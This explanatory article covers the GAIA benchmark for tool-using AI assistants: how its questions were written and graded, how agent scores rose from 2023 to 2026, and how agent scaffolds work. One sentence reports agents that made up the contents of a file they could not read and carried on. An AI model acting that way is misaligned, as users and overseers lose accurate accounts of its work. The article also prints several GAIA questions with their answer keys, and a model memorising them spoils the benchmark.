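# How AI assistants improved on GAIA, a test of multi-step questions that need tools and web browsing

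## What GAIA asks and how the first systems did

GAIA (General AI Assistants) is a benchmark, a fixed set of 466 questions that researchers use to compare AI systems. Each question has one short answer, such as a number, a name or a brief list. Finding it usually requires searching the web, opening a file, studying an image or doing arithmetic, and often several of these in a row. Researchers from Meta, the AutoGPT project and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, released GAIA in November 2023. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 with plug-in tools answered about 15% of the questions correctly, while people answered 92%. By June 2026, the top entry on Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard* had scored 93%.

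### The wager on easy but tedious questions

By 2023, language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were passing tests faster than researchers could write them. Researchers commonly responded by writing harder tests, with questions from law, medicine or advanced science. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) took the opposite approach in *GAIA*. They pointed out that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, while people without specialist training scored 34.5%. How hard a test was for people no longer showed reliably how hard it was for a model, so making exams harder for people might not make them more informative about AI.

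They also worried about grading. Few people can check a solution to a research-level mathematics problem, and nobody can quickly grade a book. A language model can do the grading, but it has to be better than the system being tested, so this method can't be used to test the best system. GAIA's questions take a while to answer, but the answers are quick to check. Mialon and colleagues compared this to proof of work, a scheme in which a computer must do a long calculation whose result anyone else can verify immediately.

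GAIA's creators hypothesized that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, depends on being as robust as an average person on tasks of this kind. Robustness here means completing a long series of steps without an error that ruins the result. A rough calculation (not theirs) shows why the number of steps matters. If a system gets each step right 90% of the time and never recovers from an error, it will finish a five-step question 59% of the time and a ten-step question 35% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a person who gets 99% of steps right will finish them 95% and 90% of the time. Real systems can notice mistakes and go back, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest how a machine that knows far more than a person could still rarely complete a task the person finds dull.

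### How annotators made and checked a question

The researchers wrote a first batch of questions and gave them as examples to paid annotators from Surge AI, a data-labelling company. Annotators normally started from a "source of truth", such as a Wikipedia article or another page likely to stay online. Sometimes the source was a file attached to the question, and a few questions are self-contained puzzles with no source. For the harder levels, the instructions recommended combining several sources.

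Each answer had to be a number or a few words, stay the same over time, and not appear in plain text on the web. The last condition is important to the design because it keeps a system from finding the answer in one search or reciting it from its training data. The system has to find the pieces and put them together. The condition held when the annotators wrote the questions, but it may not hold now. For each question, the annotator also recorded the answer, the steps and tools used to find it, and how many minutes it took.

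Two new annotators then answered each question independently. If both reached the original answer, the question was accepted. If the answers differed, the team looked for the cause and fixed the question or, if that wasn't possible, dropped it. A typical faulty question asked about a web page without specifying a date, even though different versions of the page led to different answers. The team checked 623 drafts this way, and 68% passed as written. Mialon and colleagues estimated that the whole process took two hours of annotators' time per question.

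The care taken in writing the questions makes some of them sound stilted. Real users ask vaguer questions, which a good assistant would answer by citing its sources or picking the most trustworthy one, and GAIA does not test this. It also leaves out tasks that change something in the world, such as booking a meeting or posting a comment, though an assistant may have to click through a website. All the questions are in English, and so are most of the web pages they rely on.

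### Three levels, with an example of each

GAIA sorts its questions into three levels of difficulty, using the number of steps and tools that the annotators needed as a rough measure:

- **Level 1** questions generally need no tool, or one tool and at most five steps.
- **Level 2** questions take roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools.
- **Level 3** questions may take any number of steps and tools.

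One Level 1 question concerns a clinical trial of *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium, in acne patients between January and May 2018. The system must give the trial's actual enrolment as listed on the US National Institutes of Health website. The annotator found the site, searched it for "h pylori acne", narrowed the results to clinical trials, opened the match, checked the dates, switched to a table view and found the answer, 90. The annotator counted eight steps, one tool and eight minutes. That exceeds the five steps in the definition of Level 1, so the definitions are loose. Mialon and colleagues acknowledged this and added that a question with fewer than ten steps could still be placed in Level 3 if the web navigation was difficult enough.

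The Level 2 example comes with a photograph of a pint of ice cream. The task is to say how far, in per cent, its butterfat content is above or below the US federal standard as Wikipedia reported it in 2020. A person has to work out the fat content from the photograph, find the federal figure in an old version of the Wikipedia article and take the difference, which is +4.6. The question includes the year because Wikipedia changes, so without it two careful people could give different correct answers.

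At Level 3, the example starts from NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006, in which two astronauts are visible, one much smaller than the other. NASA recruits astronauts in numbered groups. The task is to find, within the smaller astronaut's group, the member who had spent the least time in space as of August 2023, leaving out anyone who never flew, and to give that person's last name and time in minutes. Someone working it out by hand might go like this:

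1. Find the picture in NASA's archive. The caption, by Nemiroff and Bonnell (2006), in *Apollo 12*, identifies it as a photograph of Alan Bean on the Moon, with the photographer, Charles "Pete" Conrad, reflected in Bean's helmet. The smaller figure is therefore Conrad.
2. Look up Conrad's group. NASA chose him in 1962 as one of the nine members of Astronaut Group 2. Bean joined a year later, so anyone who takes the wrong man from the picture ends up with the wrong list.
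3. List the nine: Armstrong, Borman, Conrad, Lovell, McDivitt, See, Stafford, White and Young.
4. Strike out Elliot See, who died in a plane crash before his first mission.
5. Compare the other eight. Ed White flew once, on the four-day Gemini 4 mission, and died in the Apollo 1 fire before he could fly again. James McDivitt was on Gemini 4 with him but later commanded Apollo 9, so his total is higher. The others also flew at least twice, and their totals are higher too.
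6. Convert White's time, 4 days, 1 hour and 56 minutes. Four days are 5,760 minutes, and adding 60 and 56 gives 5,876.

No step in this question requires expertise, but answering it involves using an image, a biography and a list, applying an exclusion rule, making a comparison and converting units. An error in any of these steps is likely to make the answer wrong, and the final answer would not show where the error occurred.

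### Grading by quasi-exact match

GAIA's grading rule is quasi-exact match: the answer must equal the key after a few small clean-ups of format. A standard prompt tells the system to end its reply with a final answer in as few words as possible, and to avoid units, articles and abbreviations unless the question calls for them. A short program does the rest. According to the code that Hugging Face publishes, it treats three kinds of key differently:

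- If the key is a number, the program removes dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the answer and compares the two as numbers, with no margin for rounding.
- If the key is text, it ignores spaces, punctuation and capital letters.
- If the key is a list, it splits both lists at commas and semicolons, requires the same number of items, and compares them in order.

For a question about where some insect specimens from Vietnam ended up, the key is "Saint Petersburg". The program accepts "saint petersburg" but rejects "St. Petersburg" because it does not expand abbreviations. For the clinical trial question, it accepts "90" but rejects "90 patients". It also does not remove articles such as "the", as anivenu noted in *GAIA-Verified* (2026), an audit of the public answers.

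The astronaut question shows how strict the scoring can be. Its wording calls for commas as thousands separators, so a careful reader would write "White; 5,876", but the key in the paper is "White; 5876". The program splits the careful answer into three items (White, 5 and 876) and marks it wrong because the key has only two.

The scoring program checks only the final answer and gives no partial credit, so a system that makes a single mistake in the last step gets nothing for that question. Because the reasoning isn't checked, a lucky guess earns full marks. Such guesses should be rarer than on a multiple-choice exam, since the system has no options to pick from.

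### The scores in 2023

A low score on such a test can come from more than one part of the system. The **base model** is the language model that decides what to do next. The **scaffold** is the program around it that supplies tools, runs the actions the model chooses and returns the results. Together they form an **agent**. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), published scores reflect both what the model can do and what the scaffold lets it do.

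Mialon and colleagues tested GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4 Turbo without tools, and GPT-4 with ChatGPT plugins (add-ons for browsing, reading files or calculating). They also tested AutoGPT, an early open-source scaffold, running on GPT-4. For comparison, they typed the questions into a search engine and checked whether the first page of results gave the answer. The last column below shows each average score, weighted by the number of questions at each level.

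| Per cent correct | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) | All 466, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine alone | 7.4 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4, no tools | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0 | 4.2 |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, no tools | 13.0 | 5.5 | 0 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4, hand-picked plugins | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 | 14.6 |
| People | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 | 91.7 |

The 15% score for GPT-4 with plugins is an average weighted by the number of questions at each level: (146 × 30.3 + 245 × 9.7 + 75 × 0) ÷ 466 = 14.6. That is about 44 right answers at Level 1, 24 at Level 2 and none at Level 3, or 68 out of 466. Level 2 counts most in any overall GAIA score because it has more than half of the questions. A system that failed every Level 3 question could still score 84%.

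The search engine's near-zero score suggests that the annotators mostly kept the answers off the open web. Part of the gap between GPT-4 and people came from missing tools rather than weak reasoning. Without tools, GPT-4 could not open a spreadsheet or a web page, and its response to the question about the insect specimens was that it could not browse. With browsing switched on, it found the answer, Saint Petersburg, in a single search. Missing tools don't explain the whole gap, though, because GPT-4 also failed a Level 1 puzzle about a dismantled Rubik's cube that requires careful elimination but no tools.

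In 2023, AutoGPT had tools and chose among them by itself, yet at Level 2 it answered about one question in 245 correctly, fewer than GPT-4 did with no tools. Mialon and colleagues suspected that the prompts and settings AutoGPT used to call GPT-4 were responsible, and said that it needed a fresh evaluation. AutoGPT was also slow, averaging nearly 12 minutes per question at Level 2, compared with about half a minute for GPT-4 with plugins.

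GPT-4 with plugins did better, but it had human help. Plugins did not work through OpenAI's programming interface, so the researchers typed the questions into ChatGPT by hand. For each question, they guessed what the task required and chose either a mode that could run code and read files or a set of up to three plugins. They called the 15% score an "oracle" estimate because it showed what GPT-4 might do if something reliable picked its tools. Choosing the right tools is part of what GAIA is supposed to test, so in this respect the score overstates what GPT-4 could do in 2023. However, plugins kept changing or disappearing from the store during the tests, which may have lowered its score.

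Nobody can rerun the test to settle the matter, because OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024 and let existing ones continue only until 9 April, according to a notice on its community forum, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*. The 15% is best read as a rough starting point. AutoGPT's 4.7% is the closest to a fully automatic score for an agent at the time.

### Where the human score comes from

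Mialon and colleagues calculated the human score from the attempts the two new annotators made while checking the questions. It is the share of correct answers on the questions that turned out to be valid. The average attempt took about 7 minutes at Level 1, 11 at Level 2 and 18 at Level 3.

A question counted as valid if both new annotators matched the original answer, or if one matched it and the other had plainly made a mistake. At least one of the two was therefore right on every question in the sample, so their score could not have fallen below 50%. Their score of 92% means that 8% of attempts were wrong, and since no question had more than one wrong attempt, one of the two annotators erred on about 16% of the questions. At Level 3, the same calculation gives about 25%.

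The human score measures only how accurately attentive, paid people answered questions already shown to be answerable. Mialon and colleagues described these people as non-experts, which is fair with respect to the subject matter, but everyone in their breakdown of the annotators had at least a bachelor's degree. The questions also differed slightly from those given to the AI systems. About 424 of the 623 drafts passed as written, so some of the final 466 questions were presumably repaired drafts. A system that scores 92% on GAIA matches this group's error rate but may well make different errors.

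### Public and hidden answers

GAIA has a **validation set** of 165 questions with public answers, which developers can use to build and debug an agent, and a **test set** of 301 questions whose answers Hugging Face withholds. Developers submit their agent's test answers to the official leaderboard, which scores them. Mialon and colleagues gave the split as 166 and 300, but later work, including *SCOPE* (2025), gives 165 and 301. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports 53, 86 and 26 validation questions at Levels 1, 2 and 3, which leaves 93, 159 and 49 in the test set.

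The validation and test sets have almost the same mix of levels, so their overall scores are roughly comparable. Level 3 scores are harder to compare because each set has few Level 3 questions. One question changes the Level 3 score by nearly four percentage points on the validation set and by two on the test set.

Public answers can also leak into training data or turn up in a web search. Hugging Face asks developers not to train on the validation set. To download the *GAIA dataset* from its Hugging Face page, users must first agree not to repost the questions publicly, a requirement meant to keep automated scrapers out. The leaderboard once ranked validation scores too, but Hugging Face closed that ranking because it was "no longer informative". Developers can still grade their own validation runs with the public answers and the scoring program, and many published GAIA scores come from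 these runs.

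## How scores rose at each level, 2023 to 2026

The best published average on GAIA's hidden test set was about 35% in July 2024, 65% by the end of that year and 93% in June 2026. Agents improved at all three levels. Every leading agent whose level scores are known scored lowest at Level 3, but the evidence does not show that scores rose more slowly there. Agents appear to have matched the human score at Level 3 before they matched it at Level 2.

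### Why test and validation scores need separate records

Agents usually score higher on the public validation set than on the hidden test set, so a trend line that mixes scores from both could overstate or understate progress.

In *Sibyl*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) reported validation and test scores for several early systems. FRIDAY, an agent that operates a computer, scored 34.5% on the validation set and 24.3% on the test set. An agent built with AutoGen, a toolkit in which several model-driven programs exchange messages, scored 39.4% and 32.3%. Their own agent, Sibyl, scored 40.0% and 34.6%. These three agents all scored lower on the test set, while AutoGPT scored about 5% on both.

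Agents continued to score higher on the validation set than on the test set as scores rose. Omne, the agent described in *Long Term Memory* (2024), scored 46.1% on validation and 40.5% on test. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025) reports 75.2% and 67.1% for a later agent, and *AgentOrchestra* (2025) reports 93.3% and 89.0% for another.

The validation questions may be slightly easier than the test questions. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4 without tools scored 6.1% on the validation set (10 of 165) and 4.0% on the test set (12 of 300), though these counts of correct answers are small. Tuning or training on the public answers could also explain some of the gap between validation and test scores.

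Comparing a validation score with a test score can reverse a ranking, because agents usually score higher on the validation set. In February 2025, OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, scored 67.4% on the validation set. Two months earlier, an agent from the software company H2O.ai had scored 65% on the test set. If the gap between the two sets were its usual size, Deep Research would have scored lower than the H2O.ai agent on the test set.

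Scores also rise when a system gets more attempts at each question. Deep Research's 67.4% is a pass@1 score, meaning one attempt per question. It rose to 72.6% when OpenAI made 64 attempts at each question and took the most frequent answer, according to Steel.dev's *GAIA* tracker (2026), an unofficial list of results. JoyAgent scored 75.2% at pass@1 and 82.4% at pass@3, which counts a question as correct if any of three attempts is right.

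Companies themselves sometimes confuse these measures. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) withdrew an earlier company score of 77.6% on the validation set after researchers regraded 803 stored runs with the official scoring program. Counting the best result from any run would have given the same agent 83.0%.

### The record from 2023 to 2026

The leading entries of 2024 came from companies and research groups. Several used teams of agents, including the AutoGen entry and Sibyl, which had a "jury" of agents that debated the answer. In September, an agent from the start-up Trase led the leaderboard with 35.5%. In October, Omne, in which several agents share a long-term memory, took first place with 40.5%.

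Scores made two large jumps in December. McKinney (2024), in *H2O.ai Tops GAIA Leaderboard*, listed Google's Langfun agent at 49% and announced 65% for H2O.ai's agent, h2oGPTe. The h2oGPTe result used the most frequent of three answers. Gao, Walters and colleagues (2025), in *Eliza*, include Langfun in a comparison, with scores of 58.1% at Level 1, 51.6% at Level 2 and 25.0% at Level 3.

In early 2025, Trase briefly regained the lead with nearly 67%, according to Red Cell Partners' *Trase Tops Hugging Face Leaderboard Again*. H2O.ai then reported 75% in *H2O.ai Tops the General AI Assistant Test*, and in June 2025 it reported 79.7% in *H2O.ai Breaks New World Record for Most Accurate Agentic AI*. All three H2O.ai announcements gave only averages, so the company's scores at each level are missing from this record.

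*OxyGent* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives level scores for some entries lower on the leaderboard, as it stood on 22 July 2025. The paper's own agent averaged 59.1%, with 77.4% at Level 1, 56.6% at Level 2 and 32.7% at Level 3. Level scores can't be worked out from an average alone, because entries with similar averages could have very different results at each level. One entry that averaged 60.5% answered 87.1% of Level 1 questions correctly. Another averaged 59.8% but answered only 47.3% of them correctly, so it must have got about 65% of the harder questions right.

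By 16 April 2026, Steel.dev's tracker listed 18 official entries between 86.7% and 92.4%. The entries are undated, but one of Microsoft's, at 89.4%, has the version number V1217-1, which suggests mid-December 2025. Unofficial lists require caution, because the same tracker gives 86.5% for Manus, a commercial agent, while H2O.ai's post from early 2025 described Manus as level with H2O.ai's own score of 75%. The higher figure may belong to a later version or to a single level. H2O.ai also noted that Manus had used the validation set.

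The *Lemon Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives the next complete set of scores by level. Lenovo's Lemon Agent averaged 91.4% on 6 February 2026. The top entry on Hugging Face's leaderboard, dated 3 June 2026, is from CustomGPT.ai, which sells AI agents to businesses.

The table lists test results first, then validation results. A dash marks a missing level score.

| Date | System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All | Questions | Scoring |
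|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 | 14.6 | All 466 | Researchers picked the tools |
| By July 2024 | AutoGen agent | 47.3 | 28.9 | 14.6 | 32.3 | Test | Official submission |
| July 2024 | Sibyl | 47.3 | 32.7 | 16.3 | 34.6 | Test | Official, vote inside the agent |
| Sept 2024 | Trase | – | – | – | 35.5 | Test | Official submission |
| Oct 2024 | Omne | 53.8 | 37.1 | 26.5 | 40.5 | Test | Official submission |
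| By 23 Dec 2024 | Langfun | 58.1 | 51.6 | 25.0 | 49.3 | Test | Official submission |
| 23 Dec 2024 | h2oGPTe | – | – | – | 65 | Test | Official, vote over 3 attempts |
| Early 2025 | h2oGPTe | – | – | – | 75 | Test | Official submission |
| June 2025 | h2oGPTe | – | – | – | 79.7 | Test | Official submission |
| About Dec 2025 | HALO (Microsoft) | – | – | – | 89.4 | Test | Official submission |
| 6 Feb 2026 | Lemon Agent | 96.8 | 89.3 | 87.8 | 91.4 | Test | Official submission |
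| By 16 Apr 2026 | OPS-Agentic-Search; openJiuwen | – | – | – | 92.4 | Test | Official submissions, tied |
| 3 June 2026 | CustomGPT.ai | 97.8 | 91.8 | 87.8 | 93.4 | Test | Official submission |
| July 2024 | Sibyl | 60.4 | 36.1 | 11.5 | 40.0 | Validation | Vote inside the agent |
| Feb 2025 | Deep Research | 74.3 | 69.1 | 47.6 | 67.4 | Validation | Pass@1 |
| Oct 2025 | JoyAgent | 86.8 | – | – | 75.2 | Validation | Pass@1 |
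| 2026 | AgentOrchestra | 96.2 | 93.0 | 88.5 | 93.3 | Validation | Developers' reported accuracy |

The official figures for June 2026 are slightly inconsistent. The level scores correspond to 91 right answers out of 93, 146 out of 159 and 43 out of 49, for a total of 280 out of 301, or 93.0%. The listed average of 93.36% requires 281. The company's post, *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026), gives 44 out of 49 at Level 3, which would account for the extra answer. The table keeps the official figure for Level 3, but the company's count would make it 89.8%.

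Langfun's score seems to leave out one of the 49 Level 3 questions, since its 25.0% at Level 3 is exactly 12 out of 48 and its average is 148 out of 300. Counting that question as wrong would lower its Level 3 score by only half a point.

### When each level passed 50% and the human score

Level 1 scores on the test set passed 50% between July and October 2024. Sibyl answered 44 of 93 questions correctly (47%) in July, and Omne answered 50 (54%) in October. Level 2 scores passed 50% by 23 December 2024, when Langfun answered 82 of 159 questions correctly (52%), up from Omne's 59 (37%) in October.

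The date for Level 3 is harder to determine. Langfun scored 25% in December 2024 and Lemon Agent scored 88% in February 2026, but scores by level are missing for the systems that led between those dates. On the validation set, Deep Research was already close to half in February 2025, at 47.6%.

By 6 February 2026, Lemon Agent had passed the human scores at Levels 1 and 3. It answered 96.8% of Level 1 questions correctly, against 93.9% for people, and 87.8% of Level 3 questions, against 87.3%. Other agents may have passed the human scores earlier. The Lemon report claimed the best results only at Levels 1 and 2, which suggests that another agent had done at least as well at Level 3.

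Based on the known level scores, Level 2 was the last level where agents matched the human score. Lemon Agent scored 89.3%, below the human 91.8%, and CustomGPT.ai matched the human score in June 2026 with 146 of 159 questions right. People also found Level 3 harder than Level 2, so agents had a lower human score to match there.

With one fewer right answer, Lemon Agent would have scored 85.7% at Level 3 and CustomGPT.ai 91.2% at Level 2, each below the human score for that level. An agent's result can easily vary by one question from run to run. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* reports four complete runs of the same agent on the 53 Level 1 validation questions, with 44, 43, 43 and 43 right answers. Even between the two most similar runs, five questions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

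The comparison with people is also inexact because Mialon and colleagues measured human scores on questions from the whole collection, while these agents answered only the test questions. It is safer to say that the best agents had reached roughly human accuracy at all three levels by mid-2026 than to name the month they overtook people.

### Why percentages mislead near 0 and 100

From GPT-4 with plugins to CustomGPT.ai, the Level 1 score rose by 68 percentage points and the Level 2 score by 82. Level 1 had less room to rise, because it started at 30% and could gain at most 70 points.

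The same gain in points also means different things at different parts of the scale. Going from 50% to 55% eliminates a tenth of an agent's errors, while going from 90% to 95% eliminates half. Near the bottom, going from 1% to 2% doubles the number of right answers but hardly shows on a chart.

**Log-odds** reduce this distortion. If *p* is the share of questions an agent answers correctly, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), the number of right answers for each wrong one. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

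ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 10% has −2.2. Multiplying the odds by a given factor adds the same amount to the log-odds, whatever the agent's starting score.

At Level 1, GPT-4 with plugins gave 0.43 right answers for each wrong one, and CustomGPT.ai gave 45.5. At Level 2, these odds rose from 0.107 to 11.2. The odds rose by a factor of about 105 at both levels, or 4.65 in log-odds.

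| Log-odds | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with plugins, Nov 2023 | −0.83 | −2.23 | No finite value |
| Sibyl, July 2024 | −0.11 | −0.72 | −1.63 |
| Langfun, Dec 2024 | 0.33 | 0.06 | −1.10 |
| CustomGPT.ai, June 2026 | 3.82 | 2.42 | 1.97 |
| Gain from Langfun to CustomGPT.ai | 3.49 | 2.36 | 3.07 |
| People | 2.73 | 2.42 | 1.93 |

GPT-4 got no Level 3 questions right in 2023, so Level 3 has no finite starting value for that year, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Measured from Langfun's score instead, Level 3 gained 3.07 by June 2026, less than Level 1 but more than Level 2. With the company's count of 44 right answers, the gain would be 3.27.

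Scores rose at both Level 1 and Level 3, but whether the gap between them narrowed depends on the scale. In percentage points, Level 1's lead shrank from 33 for Langfun to 10 for CustomGPT.ai. In log-odds, the lead was 1.42 for Langfun and 1.85 for CustomGPT.ai, so Level 3 stayed about as far behind.

Log-odds are a convenient scale, but they don't measure ability. A gain of 1 in log-odds at Level 3 does not necessarily take as much work, or as much improvement in the underlying model, as the same gain at Level 1.

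### How far the comparison holds with so few questions

CustomGPT.ai got only two Level 1 questions wrong. One more error would have lowered its Level 1 log-odds by 0.4, and one fewer would have raised them by 0.7. The gains are therefore less precise than they look, and it is partly luck that the figures for Levels 1 and 2 are both 4.65.

Treating the questions as a random sample gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. The standard error of a log-odds value is approximately the square root of (1/right + 1/wrong), where "right" and "wrong" are the numbers of answers. Combining the errors for Langfun and CustomGPT.ai gives these approximate 95% ranges for the gain between them:

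- Level 1: 2.0 to 5.0
- Level 2: 1.7 to 3.0
- Level 3: 2.0 to 4.1

The ranges overlap so much that the order of the three gains could be due to chance. The levels may still have improved at different rates, but the ranges are no evidence that Level 3 improved more slowly.

The validation set has even fewer hard questions. *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026) compared two agents that scored 57.7% and 46.2% on its 26 Level 3 questions. A significance test gave a p-value of 0.45, so two equally good agents would often differ by at least this much. The p-value implies that the agents' results differed on only seven questions, five solved only by the higher-scoring agent and two solved only by the other. The 57.7% score has a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 75%.

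The comparison may also be weak because GPT-4's 2023 scores cover all 466 questions, while the later leaders answered only the 301 in the test set. Starting from Sibyl avoids this problem, because Sibyl and CustomGPT.ai both answered the test set. Between Sibyl in July 2024 and CustomGPT.ai in June 2026, the gains were 3.9 at Level 1, 3.1 at Level 2 and 3.6 at Level 3, so the levels rank in the same order as before.

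The separate validation record shows a similar pattern. From Deep Research in February 2025 to AgentOrchestra in 2026, the gains were 2.2 at Level 1, 1.8 at Level 2 and 2.1 at Level 3. In both comparisons, the Level 3 gain was close to the Level 1 gain.

GPT-4 got all 75 Level 3 questions wrong in 2023, but an agent with a true success rate of 4% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of doing so. If GPT-4's true rate was 4% or lower, the gain at Level 3 by June 2026 was about 5.1 or more, compared with 4.65 at the other levels. This bound is rough because the 2026 score is also uncertain, but it gives no sign that Level 3 improved more slowly.

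Log-odds can also help estimate when Level 3 passed 50% on the test set. If h2oGPTe's three levels were as far apart in log-odds as those of Langfun, OxyGent or Lemon Agent, its average of 65% in December 2024 would imply a Level 3 score between 39% and 54%, depending on which agent it resembled. Its 75% in early 2025 would imply between 52% and 66%. On that assumption, Level 3 passed 50% in the winter of 2024–25 or soon after, within months of Level 2.

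## How an agent program searches, reads files and calculates

Several research groups have added or removed parts of a scaffold (the program around the base model) one at a time to measure how much each part matters. The largest measured gains on GAIA came from giving the model web access, letting it write its actions as code, and letting it build new tools during a run. Splitting the work among several agents helped some systems but not others. Developers also attributed gains to some design choices that they never tested separately.

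### The basic loop

Almost every agent that attempts GAIA runs some version of this loop:

1. The scaffold sends the model the question, a description of each available tool and the required answer format.
2. The model replies with an action, such as a search query or a short program.
3. The scaffold runs the action.
4. The scaffold adds the result to the model's **context**, the text that the model receives each time the scaffold calls it.
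5. The model reads the longer context and either chooses another action or gives a final answer.

The loop ends when the model answers or reaches a limit. *AgentOrchestra* limits its lead agent to 50 steps. According to *SCOPE*, successful GAIA runs take 16.4 steps on average, and complex questions can take more than 30. AgentOrchestra typically takes 30 seconds and about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for a simple task, and about ten minutes and 100,000 tokens for a complex one.

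Each result makes the context longer, and long web pages can quickly exceed the amount of text a model can accept. When Hugging Face put an agent online in February 2025, one user reported that the agent had sent 419,624 tokens to a model with a maximum of 128,000, which stopped the run. Scaffolds avoid this by summarising pages, clearing old material or giving each part of the job to a separate agent with its own context.

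Error messages also go into the context, so the model can correct its mistakes. If it asks for a file that doesn't exist, the scaffold returns an error and the model can try another name. Models often fail to make these corrections. *SCOPE* examined 1.5 million lines of logs from agents working on GAIA and a similar test, and found more than 70 cases in which an agent misused a tool even though the error message listed the correct usage. In the worst cases, the agent made up the contents of a file it could not read and carried on.

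To address such errors, they had a model turn them into written rules and add these to the agent's instructions while the agent was still working. With this and a few steps for selecting and tidying the rules, the agent's GAIA score rose from 32.7% to 46.1%. Both scores count a question as solved if either of two runs was right.

Agents differ in how far ahead they plan. In the **ReAct** pattern, short for reasoning and acting, the model chooses each action after seeing the result of the previous one. In a plan-and-execute pattern, it first writes a plan, then follows it and revises it when necessary. ReAct adapts more easily to unexpected results, while a plan helps keep the agent focused on the goal during a long task.

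### What each tool does and where it fails

A **search tool** takes a query and returns a list of titles, links and short extracts. A poor query still returns a page of results, so the model may not detect the problem. In the *SCOPE* logs, some agents kept searching for one keyword when a synonym would have helped. For example, baseball statistics may list "walks" as "base on balls".

The search engine an agent uses can matter as much as the model. *JoyAgent-JDGenie*, a report from the Chinese retailer JD.com, compared four search settings on the validation set. The agent scored 75.2% with Google, 70.9% with DuckDuckGo and 58.8% with Bing. Combining all three gave 68.5%, which was lower than Google alone. The report describes the combined search as part of JoyAgent's design, but the headline score of 75.2% came from using only Google.

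JoyAgent's developers suggested that Google did better because their connection to Google let the agent filter results by date and place. Filtering by date would suit GAIA, where many questions specify a date, but the developers did not test this explanation. Google's seven-question lead over DuckDuckGo could easily be chance, but its 27-question lead over Bing is harder to explain that way.

A **page reader** takes a web address and returns the page's text. This is enough for most encyclopedia articles, but it loses pictures and layout and can miss anything that appears only after a click. A **full browser** can handle more. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft system with a browser agent called WebSurfer, which takes an instruction in plain language, performs one action and returns a screenshot with a written description of the page.

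To help WebSurfer click on the right spot, the scaffold marks the buttons and links on a screenshot, and the model chooses one. The scaffold also lists what lies outside the visible part of the page, which the model can use to judge whether scrolling might help. WebSurfer can answer a question about an entire page in one step, which avoids many rounds of scrolling. However, it can't hover over items or drag them, which makes online maps difficult to use.

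A browser also gives the model more ways to go wrong. Adding a browser agent raised AgentOrchestra's test score from 57.1% to 72.8%, but lowered JoyAgent's validation score from 70.3% to 52.7% or 58.8%, depending on how the developers arranged the agents. These results show that adding a browser can lower a score if the model handles it badly, but not whether browsers help in general, because the two systems used different models and browser tools.

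A **file reader** returns a document's contents as text. Magentic-One's version, FileSurfer, converts PDFs, office documents, images, audio and video to Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and tables. The conversion discards figures and page layout, so the agent can't answer a question about the shape of a chart. JoyAgent has 17 readers for different types of file. Each returns its results in fixed fields so that other parts of the program can find them.

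An agent program can pass images directly to a model that accepts them. A text-only model needs a written description instead, and can't recover details that the description leaves out. *Long Term Memory* describes Omne, a scaffold that automatically converts images to descriptions when it switches to a text-only model. For audio, Magentic-One relies on a speech transcript, which captures the words but no music or background sound. Its browser agent can't watch online video, but it often finds captions or a transcript.

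A **code tool** takes a program, runs it and returns the printed output or an error message. Language models can make mistakes in long calculations, while a program adds, sorts and counts exactly. The program can still calculate the wrong thing, and it will give a wrong answer if the model misread a figure on a web page. Magentic-One's Coder agent writes a new, self-contained program each time, and it sometimes fails because it tries to use a function defined only in an earlier program.

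### Magentic-One and its written records

Magentic-One divides these tools among four agents: WebSurfer, FileSurfer, Coder and ComputerTerminal, which runs the Coder's programs. A fifth agent, the Orchestrator, only has to choose which agent should act next and what to ask of it. That agent then chooses from its own short list of actions.

The Orchestrator keeps two written records. The **task ledger** holds the facts given in the question, the facts to look up, the facts to work out, some educated guesses and a plan. Keeping guesses apart from facts lets the system use what the model remembers without treating it as established. The **progress ledger** holds the answers to five questions that the Orchestrator considers before every step:

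- Is the task complete?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What should that agent do?

A counter goes up whenever the team repeats itself or fails to make progress. Once it exceeds two, the Orchestrator stops, considers what went wrong and writes a new plan. The other agents then clear their contexts, but what the team has learned stays in the task ledger.

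Fourney and colleagues give an example of a GAIA question that needs several of these agents. The question asks which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The answer must give only the city names, in alphabetical order. The illustrative run below follows Magentic-One's rules, but its wrong turn is hypothetical.

1. The Orchestrator lists the presidents' birthplaces and their longitudes as facts to look up. It records Honolulu, where Barack Obama was born, as a guess for the westernmost city.
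2. WebSurfer searches for presidents' birthplaces and opens a table that gives only the states.
3. The Orchestrator asks for cities, and WebSurfer scrolls through the same table. After three steps without progress, the counter exceeds its limit.
4. The Orchestrator notes in the task ledger that the table lacks cities. Its new plan is to search for a list of birthplaces by city.
5. WebSurfer finds one and collects the names. The Coder writes a program that sorts the cities by longitude, and ComputerTerminal runs it.
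6. The Orchestrator puts the two names in alphabetical order, separates them with a comma and submits them.

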